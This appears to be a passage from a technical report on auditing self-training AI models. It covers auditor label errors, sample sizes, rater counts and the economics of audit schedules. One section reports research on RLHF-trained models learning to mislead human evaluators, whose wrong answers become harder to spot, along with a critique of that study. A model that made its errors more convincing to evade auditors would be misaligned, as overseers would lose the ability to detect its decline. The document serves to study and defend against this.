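Let s be the share of right answers that auditors accept, and t the share of wrong answers that they reject. (If a wrong answer is like a disease, t is the auditors' sensitivity and s their specificity.) When the model's true accuracy is p, auditors accept a share

q = s·p + (1 − t)(1 − p)

of its answers. If accuracy falls by δ, they lose s·δ of these as right answers disappear and gain (1 − t)·δ as new wrong answers slip through. The visible drop is therefore

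(s + t − 1)·δ

With s and t both at 95%, a model with 90% accuracy appears to have 86%, and one with 85% appears to have 81.5%. The five-point drop looks like 4.5 points. The verdicts are also noisier, because both visible accuracies are closer to 50%. The formula for a known baseline gives these requirements:

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Visible drop | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
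| 100% | 100% | 5.0 points | 252 |
| 99% | 99% | 4.9 points | 278 |
| 95% | 95% | 4.5 points | 398 |
| 100% | 90% | 4.5 points | 284 |
| 90% | 100% | 4.5 points | 496 |
| 90% | 90% | 4.0 points | 601 |

Rejecting right answers does much more damage than accepting wrong ones, because the model gives many more right answers. An operator choosing between slightly strict and slightly lenient auditors should prefer the lenient ones, at least for detecting a drop in overall accuracy.

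The baseline has to come from the same kind of auditor as the fresh audit uses. Suppose the operator knows that true accuracy was 90% and keeps the old alarm limit of 28 wrong answers in 200. Auditors who are right 95% of the time will mark 28 answers wrong on average even if the model hasn't changed, so the alarm will go off more than half the time.

Label errors do even more harm in paired comparisons of free text. If auditors make independent mistakes on the two versions' answers, they create discordant pairs where none exist, and the audit needs about 507 shared questions instead of 216. Short answers largely avoid this problem, because auditors who see only the questions on which the versions disagree can't create false differences on the rest. With 12% disagreement, the operator needs to screen about 250 questions and have people check 30 disagreements, up from 26.

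### Correcting the estimate

An operator who knows s and t can solve the first equation for the true accuracy:

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening. If auditors accept 163 of 200 answers, or 81.5%, the corrected accuracy is (0.815 + 0.95 − 1)/0.9 = 85%.

The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier, because dividing by 0.9 magnifies the sampling error. With 200 labels, the standard error would be 2.5 points if the labels were perfect, and is 3.1 points with these auditors if their error rates are known. If the operator has to estimate s and t by testing the auditors on 100 right and 100 wrong answers, it rises to 3.7 points, and the 200 labels are only as informative as about 93 perfect ones. The correction doesn't make a drop easier to detect, since it multiplies the drop and the noise by the same factor.

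*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the correction adds a great deal of noise. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's specificity, which had been measured on only 32 women without HIV.

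It is usually better to have experts recheck a random part of the audit and to treat the ordinary auditors' labels like a model judge's. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the prediction-powered estimate has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. If ordinary auditors mark 1,000 answers and experts recheck 100 of them, the standard error would be 3.6 points using the experts' verdicts alone, 2.8 with Rogan–Gladen and 2.2 with the prediction-powered estimate.

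### When the error rate changes

A constant error rate can't make an unchanged model look worse, but a changing one can:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | True accuracy | Visible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last round | 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Worse model, same auditors | 95% | 95% | 85% | 81.5% |
| Same model, stricter auditors | 90% | 95% | 90% | 81.5% |
| Worse model, more convincing mistakes | 95% | 65% | 85% | 86% |

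If a new pool of auditors rejects twice as many right answers as the previous pool, the audit gives the same result as the five-point drop. Collecting more labels won't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Fatigue can bias the result upward if tired auditors approve answers without checking them properly, or downward if they reject whatever they can't follow.

In the last row, the model has got worse but its mistakes have become harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They studied models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are predicted to approve of. In one experiment, people had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after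 training, they accepted 41.0% of the answers from the old version and 65.1% from the new one. The model's accuracy had barely changed. An increase of that size would shrink the visible drop in the running example from 4.5 points to 0.9, and detecting a drop that small would take more than 9,000 labels.

However, there are serious doubts about that experiment. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was never given the passage at all. Under those conditions a model can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll fixed these problems in one of the experiments, while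 also switching to a newer model and making some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the experiment that produced the 65.1%, and they accept that training on human approval can encourage misleading answers. So it is plausible that such training makes models more misleading, but the reported effect is probably too large. A self-training loop puts direct pressure on a model to be persuasive if it rewards a judge's approval, but not if it rewards agreement among the model's own answers.

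Wen and colleagues' results also show how unreliable hurried auditors can be. People in their experiment misjudged 42.9% of the answers before the training. If they were equally unreliable on right and wrong answers, a five-point drop would show up as a 0.7-point drop, and detecting it would take about 30,000 labels. An operator would do much better to buy fewer labels and give auditors more time.

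Reusing an old correction is as risky with human auditors as with a model judge, because the algebra is the same. Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that any mismatch between the old and current error rates is divided by s + t − 1, so its effect on the corrected estimate grows as the markers get less reliable. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. For one model judge, s + t − 1 was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Applying the same error rates to both models could give high confidence that the worse model was better.

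### Marking both versions together

Comparing the new version with an old one protects against changes in the auditors only if the same people mark both versions' answers, preferably in the same session and in random order. If this year's auditors accept only 90% of right answers, the old version scores 81.5% and the degraded one 77.25%, so a 4.25-point drop is still visible. Random order also spreads the auditors' fatigue evenly across both versions.

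This weakens one argument for a sealed set of free-text questions. Much of its saving came from reusing last round's verdicts on the old version, which is safe only if the auditors' standards haven't changed.

Auditors shouldn't know which version wrote an answer, because someone who expects the new model to be better may grade it more leniently. Hiding the name may not be enough if one version writes longer answers or uses a recognisable layout. Wen and colleagues hid the version from their evaluators and made sure nobody saw the same question twice, since people might judge the answer more accurately the second time. An operator can do the same by randomly assigning the two versions' answers to each question to different auditors.

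Another safeguard is to slip some old answers into the new session and check whether they get the same verdicts as before. Detecting the stricter pool in the table with 80% power would take about 400 repeated answers, as many as the audit itself contains. At 50 repeats per round, that would take eight rounds, so this works better as a long-term check than as a test of one audit. Fewer repeats are enough if auditors tend to make the same mistakes on the same answers.

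None of these measures exposes mistakes that have become more convincing, because auditors will accept them wherever they appear. To find them, experts have to recheck some of the accepted answers with more time and better tools. In the last row of the table, 6.1% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 0.6% in the previous round. Rechecking 100 accepted answers and raising the alarm at three or more mistakes would catch the change about 95% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. This small amount of extra work is worthwhile because the ordinary audit can't detect this failure at all.

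### More answers or more auditors?

An operator who distrusts single verdicts might ask three people to mark each answer and take the majority. If each is right 95% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 99.3% of the time. But the extra verdicts would usually do more good on new answers. To detect the five-point drop, the two plans need:

| Each auditor is right | One auditor per answer | Three auditors per answer |
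|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 398 verdicts | 813 verdicts on 271 answers |
| 90% | 601 verdicts | 984 verdicts on 328 answers |
| 80% | 1,353 verdicts | 1,863 verdicts on 621 answers |

With a budget of 400 verdicts and auditors who are right 95% of the time, marking each item once catches the drop 80% of the time, while marking a third as many items three times each catches it only 57% of the time. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings, where rating n documents once gave more stable system rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

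Triple marking makes sense when answers are expensive to produce. If an answer costs more than about three verdicts, as it might when an agent runs for hours to produce it, the plan with 271 answers is cheaper than the one with 398.

A cheaper compromise is to get a second opinion only on rejected answers, and count an answer as wrong only if both auditors reject it. This targets the most damaging error, rejecting right answers. It needs about 290 answers and 40 to 55 second opinions, or roughly 340 verdicts. The baseline must come from the same procedure, because second opinions on rejections can only raise a score. If experts overturned every wrongful rejection of the degraded model's answers, its measured accuracy would rise from 81.5% to 85.75%, only 0.25 points below an old baseline of 86% from single verdicts.

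Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, but they studied questions without a single right answer, such as how toxic a comment is on a five-point scale. They fitted statistical models to existing ratings, simulated one AI model that matched human opinion and another that deviated from it slightly, and tested whether they could detect the difference. They report that even 5 to 10 responses per item are not enough for many common metrics, and that as many as 100 can be worthwhile.

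The need for many raters came mainly from metrics that measure how far a model is from human opinion on each item, such as mean absolute error. Suppose people would rate a comment 2.0 on average, but the five who happened to rate it average 2.4. A model that predicts 2.0 then seems to be off by 0.4, while a worse model that predicts 2.2 seems to be off by only 0.2. With 1,000 items, Homan and colleagues needed at least 25 raters per item to find a significant difference in mean absolute error. For a metric that only counts how often one model comes closer than the other, adding items helped more than adding raters. An audit of right and wrong answers averages the verdicts over all the answers, so no single answer needs an accurate score.

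Some audits do need such scores. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests how creatively models draw, chooses the number of raters from the correlation between two people's ratings of the same drawing. If that correlation is ρ, an average rating with a reliability of 0.75 requires 3(1 − ρ)/ρ raters, rounded up. In an earlier collection of drawings, ρ was 0.39 for creativity, which gives five raters. The benchmark used 12, based on a cautious estimate from a pilot.

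The total number of auditors matters too, even when each answer gets only one verdict. Suppose auditors differ in strictness, so the accuracy they report for the same model has a standard deviation of 3 points. If two auditors share 400 answers, the standard error is 2.7 points, compared with 2.0 if ten share them. With two auditors, the standard error can't fall below 2.1 points, however many answers they mark. This is the same problem as with grouped questions, except that the auditors are the groups. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that allowing for each rater's habits across items raised the budget needed for a reliable result. On one toxicity dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20.

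### When the model knows more than the auditors

Even experts with plenty of time make mistakes. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked faculty and graduate researchers to re-examine answers that six physics tests had marked wrong. Of 308 cases, only 19 were the model's fault. Another 95 were grading errors, often because software hadn't recognised an equivalent formula, such as P/(3√6) for √6·P/18. In the remaining 194, the question or the reference answer was faulty:

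| Test | Questions | With a faulty question or answer |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 86 (43%) |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 (38%) |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 26 (26%) |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 18 (18%) |
| PHYBench | 100 | 13 (13%) |

The first three tests consist of original questions written by experts, and the others draw on exercises and exams. For every test except CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the reviewers checked only questions on which all of one model's attempts had been marked wrong, so the true shares of faulty questions may be higher. For the same reason, 19 out of 308 is not the model's error rate. Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit in which FutureHouse, a research organisation, judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam likely to be wrong. HLE-Physics comes from the same exam.

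Many of these faults are ambiguities rather than wrong calculations. One CritPt question about the energy of a magnetic system did not specify which of two conventions to use, and their answers differ by a factor of four. An operator can reduce such errors by having a second person attempt each question before the audit.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with 50 unpublished research problems, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. When the experts checked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every one of those cases the model's answer was right. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

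Once a model is better than its auditors, most disagreements are the auditors' mistakes. Suppose the model is right on 98% of questions and an independent auditor on 90%. They disagree on about 12% of questions, and the model is right in more than 80% of those cases. The auditor can still detect a decline if their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, its agreement with the auditor would fall from about 88% to 84%, but detecting this would take about 350 labels, compared with 80 if every label were correct.

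Wrong reference answers can also make an improvement look like a decline. If the auditor and the old version share a misconception, the audit will count a new version's correct answer as a loss. The operator should therefore have a reviewer resolve the disagreements before acting on an alarm. It is safest to show the reviewer both solutions without saying which came from the model, since a fluent derivation from a model known to be strong could easily sway them. The reviewer should also check some questions on which the model and the reference answer agree, because both may be wrong.

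### A floor for rare failures

Label errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose auditors catch 95% of dangerous answers but also flag 1% of harmless ones. They will flag 1.00% of the answers from a model that never fails, and 1.09% from one that fails once in 1,000 answers. Telling those two models apart would take about 71,000 labels, even if the operator knew that the false-flag rate was exactly 1%. If that rate rose to 1.1%, a model that never fails would look like one that fails once in 1,000 answers.

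The Rogan–Gladen correction can't fix such an audit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it with a classifier that wrongly flagged 3 of 94 cases, or 3.2%, and sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the classifier flags less than 3.2%. With only 94 cases, the actual false-flag rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. The correction also fails when the marker misses every defect, because no formula can recover the real number from a count of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which a model judge reported no defects and people confirmed 23.

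Checking every flagged answer a second time works much better, as it does for a model judge's flags. In 3,000 answers from the model that fails once in 1,000, auditors would flag about 33, only three of them real failures. If different auditors with the same error rates checked those 33, they would confirm nearly all the real failures and, on average, only 0.3 of the false ones. This assumes that the auditors make independent mistakes. A harmless answer that looks dangerous to everyone will still count as a failure.

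A second look doesn't recover failures that the first auditors missed, so the operator also needs to estimate what share of failures those auditors catch. The operator can do this by planting known failures among the audited answers, at least for familiar kinds of failure.

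## Should every round be audited, or only some?

Second opinions and planted failures make each audit more expensive, so an operator may not want one every round. If an audit costs $2,000, one round in 20 starts a decline, and each bad round costs $10,000, the cheapest schedule is an audit about every three rounds. If damage grows from round to round, or if audits miss real drops, the best interval shrinks to about two rounds. A cheap automatic signal can lengthen the interval again, but only for the kinds of damage it detects.

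### The square-root rule

Let A be the cost of an audit, including recruiting, set-up and labels. Let λ be the chance that a round starts a decline, and L the loss from each bad round until somebody notices. The operator audits after every k-th round. For now, suppose that every audit catches any decline and that the operator then goes back to a good version.

Audits cost A/k per round. A decline is about equally likely to start in any of the k rounds, so it lasts (k + 1)/2 rounds on average. The total cost per round is therefore roughly

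A/k + λL(k + 1)/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when A/k² = λL/2, which gives

k = √(2A/(λL))

In the example this is √(4,000/500), or 2.8 rounds. Auditing every third round costs $1,667 per round in total, compared with $2,500 for auditing every round and $2,950 for every tenth.

Supercomputer engineers use the same formula to decide how often a long job should save its work. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, trace it to Young's work in 1974. The 2 in the formula is there because an error strikes, on average, halfway through an interval.

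The formula is an approximation. *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?* (Baker, 1990) solves the problem exactly for a machine whose failures only a test can reveal, and its table gives an interval of 2.97 rounds for our example. In the paper's own example, a machine earns $1,000 a day, fails every 100 days on average, and costs $100 to inspect and $5,000 to repair. Inspecting every 4.66 days gives the highest profit, $906 a day, but inspecting every ten days still gives $894.

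The operator rarely knows λ, but the exact interval matters little. After 20 rounds without a decline, λ could still be as high as 14%. A fourfold error in estimating λ makes the interval wrong by a factor of two, which raises the part of the cost that depends on the interval by 25%. Dasgupta and Mandal (2008), in *Estimation of Process Parameters to Determine the Optimum Diagnosis Interval*, are more worried about such errors in fast production lines, and combine past data with engineers' prior knowledge to reduce them. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a minimax solution that limits the worst-case cost when the failure probability is unknown.

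### Damage that compounds

So far, the fifth bad round has cost as much as the first. In a self-training loop, though, wrong answers enter the next training set and can produce more wrong answers. Suppose the second undetected round costs twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. The average loss per decline is then L(k + 1)(k + 2)/6, and the best interval is roughly the cube root of 3A/(λL), or 2.3 rounds. The total costs per round are:

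| Audit every | Constant loss | Loss grows by $10,000 each round | Loss doubles each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| round | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 2 rounds | $1,750 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 3 rounds | $1,667 | $2,333 | $2,500 |
| 5 rounds | $1,900 | $3,900 | $6,100 |

If losses double instead of staying constant, the best interval between audits falls only from three rounds to two. But auditing every fifth round then costs three times as much as the best schedule, compared with 14% more when losses are constant. An operator who doesn't know whether damage will compound should probably audit every second round, since that costs only 5% more than the best schedule if damage doesn't compound.

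*SAHOO* (2026), a framework for self-improving systems, recommends that people review the system's logs every 10 to 20 cycles. If each review costs $2,000 and every bad round loses the same amount, that interval is best only if the loss is between $200 and $800 per bad round. The framework's automatic stopping rules should catch some problems earlier, but ten rounds seems a long time to rely on them if the model's answers matter.

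### Missed drops, false alarms and rollbacks

An audit of 200 labels catches the five-point drop only 68% of the time. If P is the chance that an audit catches a decline, the decline lasts k(1/P − 1) rounds longer on average than it would with perfect audits. There are also false alarms, which stop a healthy loop. If each audit has a probability α of raising one, and a false alarm costs F, the effective price of an audit is A + αF. The rule becomes

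k = √( (A + αF) / (λL(1/P − ½)) )

With P at 68% and no false alarms, the interval between audits falls from 2.8 rounds to 2.0. If a false alarm costs $20,000 in lost time and investigation, and 4.4% of audits of a healthy model raise one, the interval rises to 2.4.

Suppose retraining adds a cost of $3,000 for each round redone. Suppose also that when an audit finds a decline, the operator doesn't know when it began, so they always go back to the previous audited version and lose all k rounds since then, including the good ones. With perfect audits, this shortens the best interval between audits from 2.8 rounds to 2.2.

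Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, studied a case where redoing work is the only loss. A language-model agent checks its work every k steps and repeats the whole segment if it finds a mistake. Because a mistake means redoing the full interval instead of half, the formula loses its 2 and becomes √(work per check/error rate) when checks take little work and errors are rare. In tests on 16-step arithmetic chains with GPT-6 Astra, which got about 5% of steps wrong, the theory correctly predicted which of the tested intervals would require the least work at each of three values for the work per check.

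Zhao and colleagues also found that if the cost of a check grows in proportion to k, checking every step is best. This matters for audits of short answers in which people mark only the answers that differ from an earlier version's. The longer the operator waits between audits, the more answers will have changed and need marking, which cancels part of the saving from auditing less often.

A large fixed repair cost instead lengthens the interval between audits. If every rollback costs $50,000, however many rounds it undoes, the interval in Baker's solution rises from 3.0 rounds to 3.5. According to Baker, this is because it is worth gambling that the machine will work a little longer.

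Aupy and colleagues point out that the latest saved copy may already contain an undetected error, so the operator also needs to keep older versions. It makes sense to save every version and audit only some, because storing a model costs far less than auditing it. After an alarm, the operator could audit the saved versions to find the last good one, but with intervals of two or three rounds this costs about as much as it saves. A version that passes an audit may still be bad. Three 200-label audits in a row will all miss the five-point drop about 3% of the time, so the operator should keep several audited versions as well as the frozen baseline.

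### 200 labels every round or 1,000 every fifth

An operator with 1,000 labels for every five rounds can spread them evenly across the rounds or use them all in one audit. This comparison assumes that each audit costs $1,000 to set up plus $5 per label, and that each point of lost accuracy costs $2,000 per round, so a five-point drop still costs $10,000 per round, as before. It also assumes that redoing a bad round costs $3,000 and a false alarm costs $20,000.

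The old accuracy is exactly 90%, and a decline starts in 5% of rounds. The alarm goes off at 31 wrong answers in 200 or 117 in 1,000, which gives roughly one false alarm in 100 rounds under either plan. Binomial calculations then give these results, counting the round in which the alarm goes off as a bad round:

| Decline | Plan | Power | Bad rounds, on average | Total cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
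| Sudden fall to 80% | 200 every round | 96% | 1.0 | $3,400 |
| Sudden fall to 80% | 1,000 every fifth round | nearly 100% | 3.0 | $4,800 |
| One point per round | 200 every round | 45% after five points | 4.5 | $4,300 |
| One point per round | 1,000 every fifth round | 99.9% after five points | 4.2 | $3,300 |

Frequent small audits are better for the sudden fall, because even 200 labels will almost certainly reveal it and each round of waiting costs at least $20,000. The large audit catches the slow decline slightly sooner on average, even though the operator may have to wait several rounds to run it. Small audits are unlikely to detect anything in the first few rounds of a slow decline.

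Most of the cost difference for the slow decline comes from setting up five audits instead of one. If set-up were free, the small audits would cost about $3,300 per round and the large ones $3,100. Frequent small audits seem better for an operator with a permanent team of auditors, and large ones for an operator who has to recruit people each time. Feeding the small audits into a CUSUM or EWMA chart would shorten the delay only slightly.

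### Economic design of control charts

Factories have studied this trade-off for decades. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) credits Duncan with the first cost model for a control chart, in 1956. Lorenzen and Vance proposed a unified version in 1986, which Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017), in *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts*, set out in full. It divides production into cycles, each running from a healthy start through a fault, its detection and its repair. The long-run cost per hour is

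expected cost of a cycle / expected length of a cycle

The length of a production cycle includes the healthy period, the time until a sample reveals the fault, and the time to find and repair the cause. Its cost includes defective products, sampling, false alarms and repairs. The designer then searches for the sample size, sampling interval and alarm limit that minimize the ratio of cost to length. *Economic Design of Fraction Defective Control Charts* applies this method to items classed only as good or bad, and allows for several sizes of fault.

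Choosing the audit interval, the number of labels and the alarm threshold together can save money. For the five-point drop, the best schedule with 200 labels and an alarm at 28 wrong answers is an audit every two or three rounds, which costs about $2,650 per round, excluding retraining. Auditing 400 labels every third round, with an alarm at 52 wrong answers, costs about $2,400 per round. The larger audit's higher power makes up for the longer interval and the extra labels.

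Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi showed that Lorenzen and Vance's cost formula is wrong for control charts with memory, such as CUSUM and EWMA, although Lorenzen and Vance believed it worked for any chart, given its average run lengths. The formula assumes that the chart is at its starting value when the fault begins, but by then it may have moved closer to the alarm limit or further from it. In 36 test cases, the cost calculated with the formula was wrong by up to 20%. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi recommend simulating whole cycles instead, and found that 10,000 cycles were enough for accurate results.

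### Where a loop differs from a factory

*A unified approach to the economic aspects of statistical quality control* names two potentially critical assumptions in designs of this kind. The first is that trouble has only one cause. The second is that the time between faults follows an exponential distribution, so a process that has run well for 100 hours is as likely to develop a fault in the next hour as one that has just started. Self-training loops may violate both assumptions. Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy rise for hundreds of steps before it collapsed, so a long run of good results can come just before the most dangerous period.

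When the risk changes, the operator can recalculate the interval with the current value of λ. If the risk rises from 5% to 20% per round, the interval should halve. *Determining the most appropiate [sic] sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986) used Duncan's model in this way to change the sampling interval as disturbances became more or less frequent. In a self-training loop, it is difficult to know that the risk has changed before a decline has happened.

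Factory models also assume that a repair restores the process to its original condition. An operator who restores an old version and repeats the same training may get the same decline. The repair has to include a change to the training, and nobody yet knows how risky the new method is, so auditing every round for a while after a rollback would be sensible.

The standard models also describe production that continues indefinitely, while a training loop may have only ten rounds. *A general model for the optimal economic design of X¯ charts* (Del Castillo and Montgomery, 1996) extends Duncan's approach to production runs of limited length. With perfect audits and the original prices, three or four audits spread over ten rounds have the lowest total cost, about $17,000. The total is $25,000 with an audit every round and $29,500 with a single audit at the end. Each schedule includes an audit after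 round ten to cover the version the operator might release.

Audit results may also arrive late. If people take a whole round to label the audit while training continues, each decline lasts one round longer, which adds $500 per round to the average cost in the example. If losses are constant, the best interval doesn't change, because the delay adds the same amount to every decline. Aupy and colleagues proved a similar result for errors in computing.

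Finally, a model can change without a round of training. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes an experiment in which an automatic file migration replaced the weights of two models partway through a run. A schedule based on training rounds would not prompt an audit after such a change, so the operator also needs an automatic record of which model file produced each answer.

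### Changing the interval after each result

On a regular schedule, the result of the last audit doesn't affect when the next one happens. Reynolds, Amin and colleagues (1988), in *X̄ Charts with Variable Sampling Intervals*, proposed taking the next sample soon if the current one is close to the alarm limit, and later if it is close to the target. They found this substantially more efficient than fixed intervals. According to Amin and Miller (1993), in *A robustness study of X-bar charts with variable sampling intervals*, the advantage holds for all but very large shifts.

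A training loop can conveniently stop for an audit only between rounds. *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using variable sampling* studies a similar restriction, in which samples can be taken only at fixed times but the operator may skip some of those times. Sampling this way detected shifts faster on average than regular sampling, and about as fast as schemes that can sample at any time.

Suppose the operator waits three rounds after an audit with 21 or fewer wrong answers in 200, but audits the next round after one with 22 to 27. The alarm still goes off at 28. The operator then audits a healthy loop every 2.4 rounds on average. If accuracy falls by five points, the decline lasts 2.4 rounds on average, compared with 2.8 for regular audits at the same average rate. The benefit is modest because the operator still has to wait for the first audit after the decline begins. This schedule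 also gives the operator a useful next step after an undecided result.

Skip-lot inspection reduces the number of audits after a run of good results. Under ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), a standard for checking batches of goods, a product can qualify after ten good batches in a row. Inspectors then check two randomly chosen batches in every five. ISO intends the method for high-quality products from a supplier with effective quality controls.

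The standard suits a self-training loop less well because it applies to a single production process. Ten good batches are evidence about the next one only if the process stays the same, but each round of self-training changes the model that will generate the next round's data. Random selection also lets declines last longer. With perfect audits, a decline lasts 2.5 rounds on average if the operator audits 40% of rounds at random, but only 1.8 if the audits alternate between gaps of two and three rounds. Randomness is useful against a supplier who might send better goods on inspection days, but in a loop it helps only if a person or the model could behave differently in audited rounds.

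### Light checks and release audits

An operator can combine large and small audits. Suppose they keep the 1,000-label audit every fifth round and check 20 labels in each of the other four, with an alarm at eight wrong answers. A model with 90% accuracy almost never sets off the alarm in a small check, and one that has fallen to 80% does so 3% of the time. But if accuracy has collapsed to 50%, the small check catches it 87% of the time, and the average number of bad rounds falls from 3.0 to 1.1.

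At $2,000 per point, this saves about $150,000 per collapse. If the auditors are already available, the extra labels cost only $80 per round, so the checks pay for themselves if such a collapse happens more than once in about 1,900 rounds. If every check costs another $1,000 to set up, the break-even point is one collapse in about 170 rounds. Light checks are good value for catching collapses, but they can't replace the large audit.

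Another mixed schedule requires a thorough audit before release. In *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, the early stages of the loop run automatically in an isolated environment, but a human must approve each new model before it reaches users. Keeping bad versions away from users lowers the cost of a bad round. If the only loss is $3,000 for each round the operator has to redo, the formula without the 2 gives an interval of nearly four rounds, compared with 2.2 when bad versions also do $10,000 of harm per round.

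### Audits triggered by a cheap signal

The operator could also monitor the loop automatically and call in human auditors when something looks wrong, such as a rise in disagreement between versions, a fall in a model judge's scores or a fall in entropy. For short answers, Balachandran's certificate can show that a round needs no human labels. Li's rule for labelling more items as evidence builds up applies the same idea within an audit.

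*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a trigger of this kind, called D3M. It uses disagreement to detect when new data make a model less accurate, while trying to ignore harmless changes. The paper proves that D3M has a low false-alarm rate and detects failures reliably under certain assumptions, and reports tests on images and health data. But D3M was designed for changes in a model's inputs after release, and in a self-training loop the model itself changes, so those guarantees don't automatically apply.

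Suppose a signal catches 80% of declines in the round where they start and goes off by mistake in 10% of healthy rounds. It stays silent during the other 20% of declines, as a judge's scores might if training made wrong answers more convincing. Scheduled audits then have to find only one decline per 100 rounds, and the square-root rule gives an interval of about six rounds. The table shows the total cost per round with perfect human audits, the original prices and a constant loss. The last column shows what happens if the operator was wrong about the signal and it catches only 20% of declines:

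| Schedule | Signal catches 80% | Signal catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 rounds, no signal | $1,670 | $1,670 |
| Every 6 rounds, plus triggered audits | $1,360 | $2,050 |
| Every 3 rounds, plus triggered audits | $1,550 | $1,790 |
| Triggered audits only, over 50 rounds | $2,700 | $6,000 |

With a good signal, the operator can halve the number of scheduled audits and still save money. But if the signal is worse than expected, the operator pays more than they would have without it. Relying on the signal alone is the most expensive choice even when it catches 80% of declines, because any decline it misses continues until the end of the run. These figures assume a constant loss, so the difference would be larger if the damage compounded.

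The danger is greatest when training rewards whatever the signal measures. Agreement among a model's answers, for example, can rise during a collapse, so an operator who waits for it to fall may never call the auditors. A safer plan starts with scheduled audits every two or three rounds and uses the signal only to add more. The scheduled audits can also show whether the signal misses declines, which the operator needs to know before relaxing the schedule.
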